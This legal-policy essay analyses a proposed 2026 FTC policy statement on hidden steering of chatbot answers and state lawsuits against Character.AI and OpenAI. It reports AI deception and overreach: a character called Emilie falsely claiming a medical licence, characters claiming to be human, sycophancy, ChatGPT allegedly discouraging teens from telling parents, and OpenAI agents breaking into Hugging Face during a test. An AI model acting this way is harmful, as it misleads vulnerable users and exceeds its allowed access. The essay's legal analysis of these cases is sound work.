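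The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July, after a 2-0 vote. The public could comment until the end of July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the draft as a proposal. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC plans to apply Section 5, without binding courts or creating new penalties.

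### How the FTC reaches deception

The FTC first argues that AI companies have presented their systems to the public, openly or by implication, as ones that "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) lists some of the marketing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI behind this conclusion, such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion".

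The FTC reasons that consumers who hear such claims expect a chatbot to pursue their objectives, so a developer that secretly gives it a conflicting objective is likely to mislead them. The law firm Spencer Fane lists the agency's examples, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The FTC considers the deception material because people use these claims to choose a system. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) quotes the agency's concern that a developer's "hidden agenda" could leave consumers paying for a service that does not behave as advertised, or relying on worse answers.

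The developer's motive makes no difference, and neither does a state law that required the change. The FTC would not ban any particular aim, and the developer can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly telling users what it has done.

This concern is reasonable because users can't look up the instructions a developer gave its model, though they can sometimes catch a hallucination by looking up the fact. Most people don't check anyway. According to PPC Land, the FTC cites a Forbes column about Anthropic research for the figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

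Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees with the draft that AI has no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant, and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is not enough. He also wants the FTC to keep and expand footnote 46, which deals with hallucinations.

### Hallucinations and hidden aims

In that footnote, the FTC distinguishes design-based steering from hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that such hallucinations do not by themselves raise a concern under Section 5. A company could still break the law by misstating how often its model hallucinates, as Texas accused Pieces of doing.

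Suppose one chatbot tells a pregnant woman that a medicine is safe because it has confused two drugs. Another gives her the same answer because its developer, which has a deal with the manufacturer, told it to play down the risks. Both answers are equally dangerous, and the FTC's 1983 test is based on the effect on the consumer. Yet under the draft only the second developer seems to face legal risk, so the draft can easily be read as requiring intent without saying so.

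The better explanation is that the FTC is asking whether the developer told the truth about what its system was designed to do, rather than whether an output such as "this medicine is safe" was true. A hallucination is consistent with a developer's promise to aim for the best answer, because the developer has not promised to succeed, but an instruction to protect a drug company's sales contradicts that promise.

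In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case about a similar kind of statement, company directors said they were borrowing money to improve the business when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The court treated their purpose as a fact that they had misstated. A developer's purpose can likewise be a fact about its product, and the FTC would have to prove it like any other fact.

The footnote makes the purpose of the design relevant, but the FTC would still not have to prove scienter, so a developer could be liable without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a developer might sincerely believe that its adjustments made the model's answers fairer and assume that users knew about them. It could not be guilty of fraud, but it could be liable under Section 5 if reasonable users had been led to expect something else.

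In practice, the difference may be smaller. An outsider who sees only a false answer usually can't tell which kind of error produced it, so the FTC would need training guidelines, system prompts or staff testimony. A lawyer in a fraud case would want much the same evidence.

Some errors are partly deliberate. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where that made no sense. The FTC could call this steering because Google tuned the system deliberately, while Google could call it a technical failure because it did not intend to produce those pictures.

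A developer's response to a known error raises a similar difficulty. A model trained on users' ratings may learn to agree with them, which the developer could plausibly call a side effect at first. If the developer later measures the problem, has a cheap fix, and leaves the model unchanged because flattered users return more often, retaining users has arguably become one of the system's aims. The phrase "resource constraints" gives the developer some basis for arguing that a fix was too expensive.

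Footnote 46 would probably not help the sofa shop much. The FTC wrote the draft for companies that market AI systems, and its theory depends on what those companies promise about those systems. The sofa buyer relied on an express statement that she had 60 days to return her purchase. That statement was false whether or not anyone had described the chatbot as an expert, and the draft does not amend the 1983 test that covers it. The shop's lawyer would still quote the footnote, and no court has considered how broadly it applies.

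### Did the companies promise neutrality?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that the FTC has identified a promise that it can enforce. ICLE agrees that AI companies are generally subject to the FTC Act and that false advertising about AI can be deceptive. But it points out that the major developers do not promise perfect accuracy and warn users of errors. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently before relying on them.

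These warnings tell users that a chatbot makes mistakes, but not that its developer is steering its answers. Similarly, a financial adviser who warns clients that some investments will lose money still misleads them if he secretly earns a commission on the ones he recommends. The warnings would be a good defence if the FTC accused developers of guaranteeing the truth, but the agency accepts that developers claim only to strive for it.

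Sayyed's objection is harder to answer. He regards much of the marketing as puffery, exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. He also objects to treating different companies' slogans as one promise by the whole industry. A developer that calls its chatbot a "thinking partner" may not have promised the same thing as one that calls its chatbot truth-seeking.

The FTC does not always need a survey to show what an advertisement implies. In *Kraft v FTC* (1992), Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. The FTC found that this implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, when some of the calcium was lost in processing. A federal appeals court upheld the decision without requiring a consumer survey because the implied claim was reasonably clear from the advertisements. It is much less clear that "Like an expert in your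 pocket" implies anything about how a developer trained its model.

The 90% figure is not conclusive either because, as Sayyed notes, people may rely on a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. It could easily strengthen its case by asking users which objectives would surprise them. It could also look for better evidence that secret ideological steering happens. Sayyed traces the central factual claim to a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks, and the law firm BCLP (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

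### Who decides what is accurate?

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that there is no unaltered, accurate model to compare a steered one with. A newly trained language model reproduces patterns in text and is not much use for answering questions. Its developer turns it into a chatbot through further training, often by having people choose which of several answers they prefer. Every public version therefore reflects somebody's judgment about what makes a good answer.

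The groups consider those judgments protected speech. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as expression, and warned the government against trying to correct the balance of private speech. Sayyed adds that the ruling did not decide the status of AI training. The groups compare the proposal to a hypothetical federal agency that required newspapers to print a prominent disclaimer if it thought they had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines. They also argue that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5.

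The newspaper example is convincing against a general duty of accuracy but weaker against a rule on hidden aims. If a newspaper advertised that nobody could buy a good restaurant review and then sold them, the FTC could presumably act without judging the restaurants. It could handle AI the same way, by comparing what a developer told the public about its system with what the developer trained or instructed the system to do. The three groups accept that the agency may police AI companies' marketing claims.

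The FTC's terms "accuracy" and "best output" are hard to apply when people ask chatbots for advice, such as whether to leave a marriage. Sayyed would limit the policy to verifiable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint.

He also criticises the choice of examples. The FTC objects to undisclosed aims such as "equity" and correcting "historical injustices", but exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the constitution does not protect. A user whose request is refused on safety grounds also doesn't get what she asked for. The exemptions may be sensible, but the FTC does not show that consumers expect safety limits and would be surprised by the other aims. One of the clearest real incidents does not fit the FTC's examples. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in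 answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and said it would start publishing them. A neutral policy would cover that incident too, though xAI could argue that a rogue employee's aim was not its own.

Civil rights groups, including the ACLU (2026), also responded. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that more than a decade of research contradicts the assumption that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate.

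A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports the NCLC. It found that a hospital program for choosing patients who needed extra care used their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Correcting for this made it better at finding people who needed care. But a lender that adjusts its predictions so that two groups receive loans at the same rate may predict defaults less accurately. The FTC would need to show which kind of change a company had made, because "equity" in a design document could refer to either.

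### What a company would have to disclose

A developer that wants to keep an unexpected aim would have to tell users about it repeatedly and prominently. The experiments on AI warnings give some reason to doubt how much people would notice. But a user who learns that a chatbot favours manufacturers that pay can switch to another one, whereas a general warning about errors leaves the user to judge each answer separately.

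Deciding which aims to mention is difficult. The FTC concedes in another footnote that the exact line for bias may be hard to draw. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, but a link to one probably would not satisfy the FTC, which objects to disclosures buried in terms of service. Listing every aim in the chat window would be no better, since few people would read the list.

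The wording could also cause a constitutional dispute. American law lets the government require some factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses. Sayyed thinks the FTC would have trouble if it made a developer describe its design choices as "ideology". A factual sentence such as "We instruct this chatbot not to discuss candidates for office" would be safer and more informative.

### Does Section 5 override Colorado's AI law?

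Under the US constitution, federal law can displace a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Using Colorado as its example, the FTC argues that a state law against discriminatory effects may pressure a company to make its model less accurate, and that the company deceives users if it does so without telling them. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) concluded that a state law with this effect requires deception and is therefore "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

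Colorado had already repealed the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" at the centre of the dispute, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The draft names the law that replaced it, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A more basic weakness in the argument is that, even if a state law did require a company to change its model's answers, the company would deceive users only by hiding the change. Sayyed points out that the company could obey the state law and also make the disclosure that the FTC recommends. State and federal law would conflict only if a state law both required the change and prohibited the company from mentioning it. ICLE, which shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules, knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both.

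A policy statement is also a poor way to override a state legislature. Courts decide whether federal law displaces state law, and they give limited weight to agency opinions that have not gone through formal rulemaking. To create binding national obligations, the FTC would have to use a slower procedure that includes hearings and court review.

Sayyed would replace the whole discussion with the narrower point that obeying state law is no defence to deception. Federal courts have long accepted something close to this. In *Spiegel v FTC* (1976), an appeals court held that a catalogue company could violate Section 5 by suing customers from distant states in its home state of Illinois, even if Illinois law allowed it. Likewise, a developer that changed its model's answers to comply with Colorado law could be liable for concealing the change, and the Colorado law would remain in force.

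## State lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The FTC's proposal would leave most accidental false answers alone, but state officials have gone further. In 2026 they sued Character.AI and OpenAI, partly over things the companies' chatbots told people. No court appears to have decided whether any of the states' claims is right.

The states are mostly using old laws on consumer protection and professional licences. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that regulators generally don't object when a licensed professional uses AI as an aid, and are more interested in AI products that offer to replace the professional.

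### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, such as celebrities, cartoon animals and invented friends. Users can create a character by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The company's language model then produces the character's side of each conversation.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), one of its investigators searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine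 at Imperial College London and, when asked directly, to hold a Pennsylvania licence, but the licence number it gave him was false. By mid-April 2026, Emilie had had about 45,500 user interactions.

Pennsylvania sued on 1 May under its Medical Practice Act, a licensing law rather than a consumer protection law. The Act bans anyone without a licence from practising medicine or claiming to be authorised to practise it. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured, and the court must order the company to stop if the state proves a violation. The provisions it relies on do not mention knowledge, carelessness or a patient's belief.

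Attribution is harder because Character Technologies, the company behind the site, never claimed to be a doctor, and the Act applies to a "person", while Emilie is a chatbot. Pennsylvania argues that the company practised medicine through its AI system. This fits the Restatement, which treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, but the company can reply that a user, not its staff, made Emilie a psychiatrist.

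### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky had sued four months earlier, on 8 January. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the case the first of its kind by a state. Much of the complaint is about sexual conversations with children and encouragement of self-harm, but its first count alleges unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices and covers statements by both the company and its characters.

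Character.AI has said on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Its lawyers could argue that this is an aim, not a promise. Co-founder Noam Shazeer told an interviewer in January 2023 that the service would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". The FTC would normally expect evidence for a health claim like this, though the company could argue that an interview is not an advertisement.

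Kentucky alleges that some characters told users they were real people, and that others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave children mental health advice. It also alleges that the company never told consumers its chatbots would claim to be real, and basing a claim on this omission partly avoids the attribution problem. Italy's competition authority took a similar approach to DeepSeek's missing warnings.

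Some evidence suggests that users believed the characters' claims to be real. Kentucky cites reviews in Apple's App Store, and Character.AI's help pages had an entry for users who thought a real person had taken over the conversation. The company explained in the entry that characters "are good at pretending to be real".

Texas has made similar accusations without suing Character.AI. In August 2025, the state began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had deceptively marketed themselves as mental health tools, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025). Paxton said such chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) mentions characters presented as a "psychologist"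 or "therapist".

### Fiction with a label

The law firm Dechert summarises the company's defence: the characters are fictional, people use them for role-play, and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer.

The point about fiction has some force, because someone who knows that a conversation is make-believe is not misled by it. Nobody accuses a television company of practising medicine because an actor plays a surgeon. A user who opens a chat described as "You are her patient" has arguably agreed to a game, and the Pennsylvania investigator had created a character of his own to play.

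But an actor cannot ask viewers about their symptoms and offer them an assessment. A real patient might well ask whether a doctor is licensed in their state, and Emilie's answer gave no hint that it was still part of the role-play. The company could train its characters to drop the role when someone asks about their credentials. This would spoil some role-play, and the model would sometimes misjudge what the user wanted, but medical stories rarely depend on a character claiming to hold a real licence.

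The label is better than DeepSeek's general warning in one respect, because it contradicts the specific falsehood. A user who reads and believes that Emilie is not a real person also knows that Emilie is not a licensed doctor. Kentucky responds that the characters contradict the label. A fixed notice cannot change to rebut a character that insists it is human, and the user's attention is on the character.

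In December 2024 Character.AI promised a stronger disclaimer on characters with titles such as "psychologist" or "doctor", instead of banning them. Kentucky considers that inadequate, especially for children. In its complaint, it quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. If Character.AI had aimed its characters at children, this lower skepticism would count against the company under a test like the FTC's. The company could answer that it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, although Kentucky alleges that children can get around this by entering a false date of birth.

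### Forty attorneys general and a bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible litigation liabilities. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell substantially everything it owned "free and clear" of claims.

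Two days later, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, which did not include Texas's, filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states had been investigating the company since a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024, and that the group reserved the right to oppose a sale.

The notice was not a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it went bankrupt, but failed. They now wanted any buyer to accept similar terms, including:

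- age checks that do not depend only on a declared date of birth;
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human;
- a chance for users to delete their data before a sale.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions. The judge could still add conditions when approving a sale.

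In November the group grew to 42 and asked the court to reject the planned sale of users' chats. The group said the company had more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general quoted the privacy policy, in which the company told users that it did not sell personal information.

That promise could lead to a separate deception case. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for trying to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. Congress later required extra safeguards when bankrupt companies want to sell personal data they had promised not to transfer. But Bot Mutiny points out that Character.AI's policy allowed transfers, so those safeguards may not apply. The company also says it is not selling data to a data buyer, because the chats will go to a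 new owner of the platform.

The new owner would be Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up in November. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, explains that the judge made Character.AI reveal the buyer's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. The buyer first offered $10 million and won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

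In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer. This promise can only cover accounts the company recognises as children's. The states think it probably misclassified many children's accounts as adults', since it did not verify ages adequately from 2022 to 2025. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

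### What insolvency does to remedies

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. State governments can generally continue cases that enforce consumer protection or licensing laws, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can still seek judgments. But they can collect money only through the bankruptcy, where they compete with the company's other creditors.

Penalties could quickly use up the money from the two winning bids. Kentucky can seek up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, so 26,000 violations at the maximum rate would come to about $52 million, roughly the total of the bids. If the case turned into a liquidation, penalties that do not compensate anyone would normally rank behind ordinary debts. This is fair to the other creditors, who did not deceive anyone, but it also means a penalty has little effect on a company that is already insolvent.

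An order to stop costs the creditors much less. But if the sale goes through, Character Technologies will soon have no chatbot to stop. The buyer would argue that it took the business free of the old claims. It could cite *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), in which the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let the buyer of an airline's assets take them free of employees' discrimination claims.

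A free and clear sale would not shield the buyer from liability for what the characters tell people afterwards. If Emilie still says it has a licence, Pennsylvania can sue the new owner over the new statements. Under a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, the state could repeat the investigator's questions and would not have to investigate what the new managers knew.

Kentucky has another option because it also sued the founders, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The company's bankruptcy does not automatically halt the claims against them, and since *Harrington v Purdue Pharma* (2024) a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Kentucky's evidence about the founders is that they had worked on chatbots at Google that Google declined to release because of safety concerns. This shows that they knew about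 a general risk, but not that they knew about any particular character's false credentials.

### Eleven suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a much larger defendant and is not bankrupt. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued later that month, and California sued on 16 November.

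In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter warning 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. A company that received the letter will find it harder to argue that it did not know about the problem.

The allegations fall into three groups, which differ in how far they depend on ChatGPT's answers.

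| Type of allegation | Examples | Does it depend on outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about safety | Arizona and California accuse OpenAI of deceiving people about how safe its AI is | Mainly as evidence that the claims were false |
| Deceptive or harmful behaviour by the chatbot | Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and pretends to be compassionate | Yes |
| Unfair design | Texas alleges that ChatGPT is addictive to children | Partly, because the answers may be what keeps children using it |

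The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents the case as one about ChatGPT's safety. Attributing statements to the company is as simple here as in the FTC's advertising cases, but the states must still find statements specific enough to be false. Conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice would help prove that such a statement was false, but a company can promise to work hard on safety without guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong.

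California's case against OpenAI covers more than chatbots. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. That part of the case is based on the agents' actions and does not require that a consumer believed a false answer.

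Iowa's claims depend most directly on outputs. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT acts agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Acting this way is not obviously a false statement of fact. If ChatGPT tells a lonely user "I care about you", a court would want to avoid a trial on whether software can care. It could ask whether reasonable users take the sentence literally and whether it affects their choices, such as whether to keep paying for a subscription.

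Legal claims about how a chatbot describes itself avoid the Hangzhou court's concern that a developer cannot realistically check every answer. A developer knows that its chatbot is not human and has no medical licence. These facts are the same in every conversation, and the developer can check them as easily as the sofa shop can check its 30-day returns policy. The court's concern still applies to dangerous medical advice, because the accuracy of that advice can depend on the patient and on facts that the developer never sees.

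Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. This could count as unfair design even if every sentence in the conversation is true, but Arizona would have to satisfy the version of the unfairness test that its courts apply. Texas has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's summary of that case, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, describes allegations of harmful advice and addictiveness.

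OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Users are supposed to be at least 13, and those under 18 are supposed to have a parent's permission. The teenage version has safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, and ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users go to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

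An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users. If 100 teenagers average 15 minutes a day, one could be spending six hours while the other 99 average less than 12 minutes. The states' stronger evidence will presumably be about teenagers like that one. But the average does make it harder to argue that ChatGPT is addictive to teenagers in general.

All the suits were at an early stage in early December. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A settlement could give them both without a ruling on whether a chatbot's statements count as deception by its developer. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a trial over social media addiction, and agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children.

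### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's content?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. If a diner posts a false restaurant review on a website, the restaurant can sue the diner but usually not the website. The protection also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a company can use it as a defense when a state attorney general sues under those laws.

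The Act defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so two parties can be responsible for the same sentence. Kentucky argues that the characters' messages are the company's own content because the company trained the model, set its safety filters and controlled how it simulates people.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared chatbots to search engines and autocomplete because they respond to a user's prompt and draw on text that other people wrote. The comparison is strongest when a chatbot repeats what a website says, but it is weak for Emilie's licence number, which no website or user appears to have supplied.

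The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the unlawful part of the resulting profiles. Under this test, Emilie's creator would be responsible for the description "Doctor of psychiatry", and Section 230 might protect the company if the state sued over that description alone. But the company's model seems to have contributed what made the later claim unlawful, the false statement that Emilie had a licence.

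Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v Google* (2023). He suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics does more than choose or organise other people's content, and so would fall outside the protection. His remark is not binding, but it fits the wording of the Act.

Section 230 does not protect a company from lawsuits over false statements about safety, because those statements are the company's own. It may not block lawsuits over product design either. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they blamed for a fatal car crash, because their claim was about how Snap had built its app rather than anything its users had posted.

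### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment is the more serious defence. Its main test so far was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the wrongful death lawsuit that set off the states' investigations. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI character based on *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included product liability, negligence and violation of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices. She alleged that the product had passed itself off as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist.

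The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that its characters' words were protected speech, like the words in video games and other media, and that its users had a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including the one for deceptive practices. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

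The ruling is narrow. Judge Conway left open the possibility that the output is speech, and she was considering the complaint before anyone had produced evidence. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design and not from the ideas it expressed. This resembles the distinction in *Winter* between a book as an object and the ideas in it, but the distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot because its design determines what it writes.

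The company asked to appeal at once. It warned that the decision could affect millions of Americans' access to information through AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question, and other judges are free to disagree with Judge Conway.

Courts might well treat a chatbot's answers as speech. People read them for information and entertainment, and in *Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects violent video games, even when they are sold to children. A state that could freely ban chatbot answers could ban accurate ones about abortion or a governor's record. Free-speech groups raised a similar concern about the FTC's proposal on steered answers. It would be safer to treat the output as speech and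 then ask whether the state may regulate that kind of statement.

This would still leave the states with much of their cases. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, including false advertising about a chatbot's safety. A character's lie inside a conversation is less clearly commercial. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, after a man lied at a public meeting about having one. But the leading opinion distinguished lies told to gain money or some other material benefit. Pennsylvania could point out that Character.AI sold subscriptions for $9.99 a month, though the investigator's account was free and nobody asked him to pay for an assessment.

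The two federal defences also conflict. The company would argue under Section 230 that the words are somebody else's, but under the First Amendment it would naturally argue that they are its own expression. In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used this conflict against a platform, reasoning that if its recommendations were its own speech, Section 230 did not cover them. A company can avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. But users have little interest in receiving a false medical licence number unless they know it is part of a story.

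An order limited to that kind of statement would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on every character who plays a doctor. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Pennsylvania has asked the court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully, but has not defined what a fictional doctor may still say. A narrower order could let Emilie remain a psychiatrist in a story, as long as the character never claims a real licence or offers a real assessment.

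## Laws that bar blaming the AI: Utah and California

Pennsylvania has to persuade a court that Emilie's false claim to hold a medical licence counts as the conduct of Character Technologies. Laws in Utah and California make this kind of argument easier by barring a company from blaming its AI as a defence. Each law removes only that defence, so the person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including what the company knew if the claim is for fraud.

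### Utah's rule for consumer protection cases

The Utah Legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024, re-enacted its main rule in *S.B. 226* (2025) and made further amendments in 2026. Under the current text, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of breaking a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the unlawful act or helped with it.

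The rule covers every statute that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. The most important of these for false answers is the Consumer Sales Practices Act, the state's general ban on deceptive selling. The rule's wording does not limit it to cases the division brings, so it should also help consumers who sue under that Act themselves. The rule does not apply to ordinary claims for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, which come from judge-made law.

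The definition of generative AI leaves another gap because it covers only systems that simulate human conversation with consumers and produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. An AI agent that calculates customers' bills without talking to anyone seems to fall outside it. A company that overcharged people through such an agent could try to blame the software, though a court would probably reject the argument.

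The Act also requires a business that sells to consumers to tell them they are dealing with AI, but only if they clearly ask. Members of licensed or state-certified occupations must disclose this without being asked before a high-risk conversation, such as one in which the AI collects health data or gives personal medical, legal or financial advice.

A company is safe from enforcement of these disclosure rules if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. This safe harbour does not cover anything else the chatbot says, so a shop could still be liable if its properly labelled chatbot gives a false answer about returns.

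The division can fine a company up to $2,500 for each breach of the disclosure rules. A court can also order the company to give up money it received through the breach, and can pass that money on to injured customers. According to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill*, the 2024 version gave consumers no right to sue under the AI law itself.

It is unclear whether Utah has relied on the no-defence rule in a case. The state sued Snap in June 2025, partly over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. The rule would matter in that case if Snap blamed the chatbot for its answers.

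### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. That covers the sofa shop, a contractor that customised the shop's chatbot, and the developer of the underlying model. None of them may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Unlike Utah's rule, it applies to civil claims in general, including fraud and negligence. It has no disclosure rules, safe harbour or fines of its own.

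The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of AB 316, explains how a company might make the argument the bill forbids. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent event breaks the connection between the carelessness and the injury, and a company might claim that its AI's decision was such an event. In the analysis's example, a firm skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars, and a car that reaches an unmarked road closure speeds up instead of stopping and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the firm cannot blame the software's "decision", but the pedestrian still has to show that skipping the tests was careless and caused the injury.

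TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability. Together with the California Chamber of Commerce, it also warned that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The legislature responded by adding a list of what defendants may still use:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
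- evidence that another person or company was partly at fault.

The bill then passed by votes of 78-0 and 38-0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the bill, Character Technologies could still argue in California that a user was partly to blame for a character like Emilie. It could also still raise Section 230 and the First Amendment, which are federal defences that a state cannot remove.

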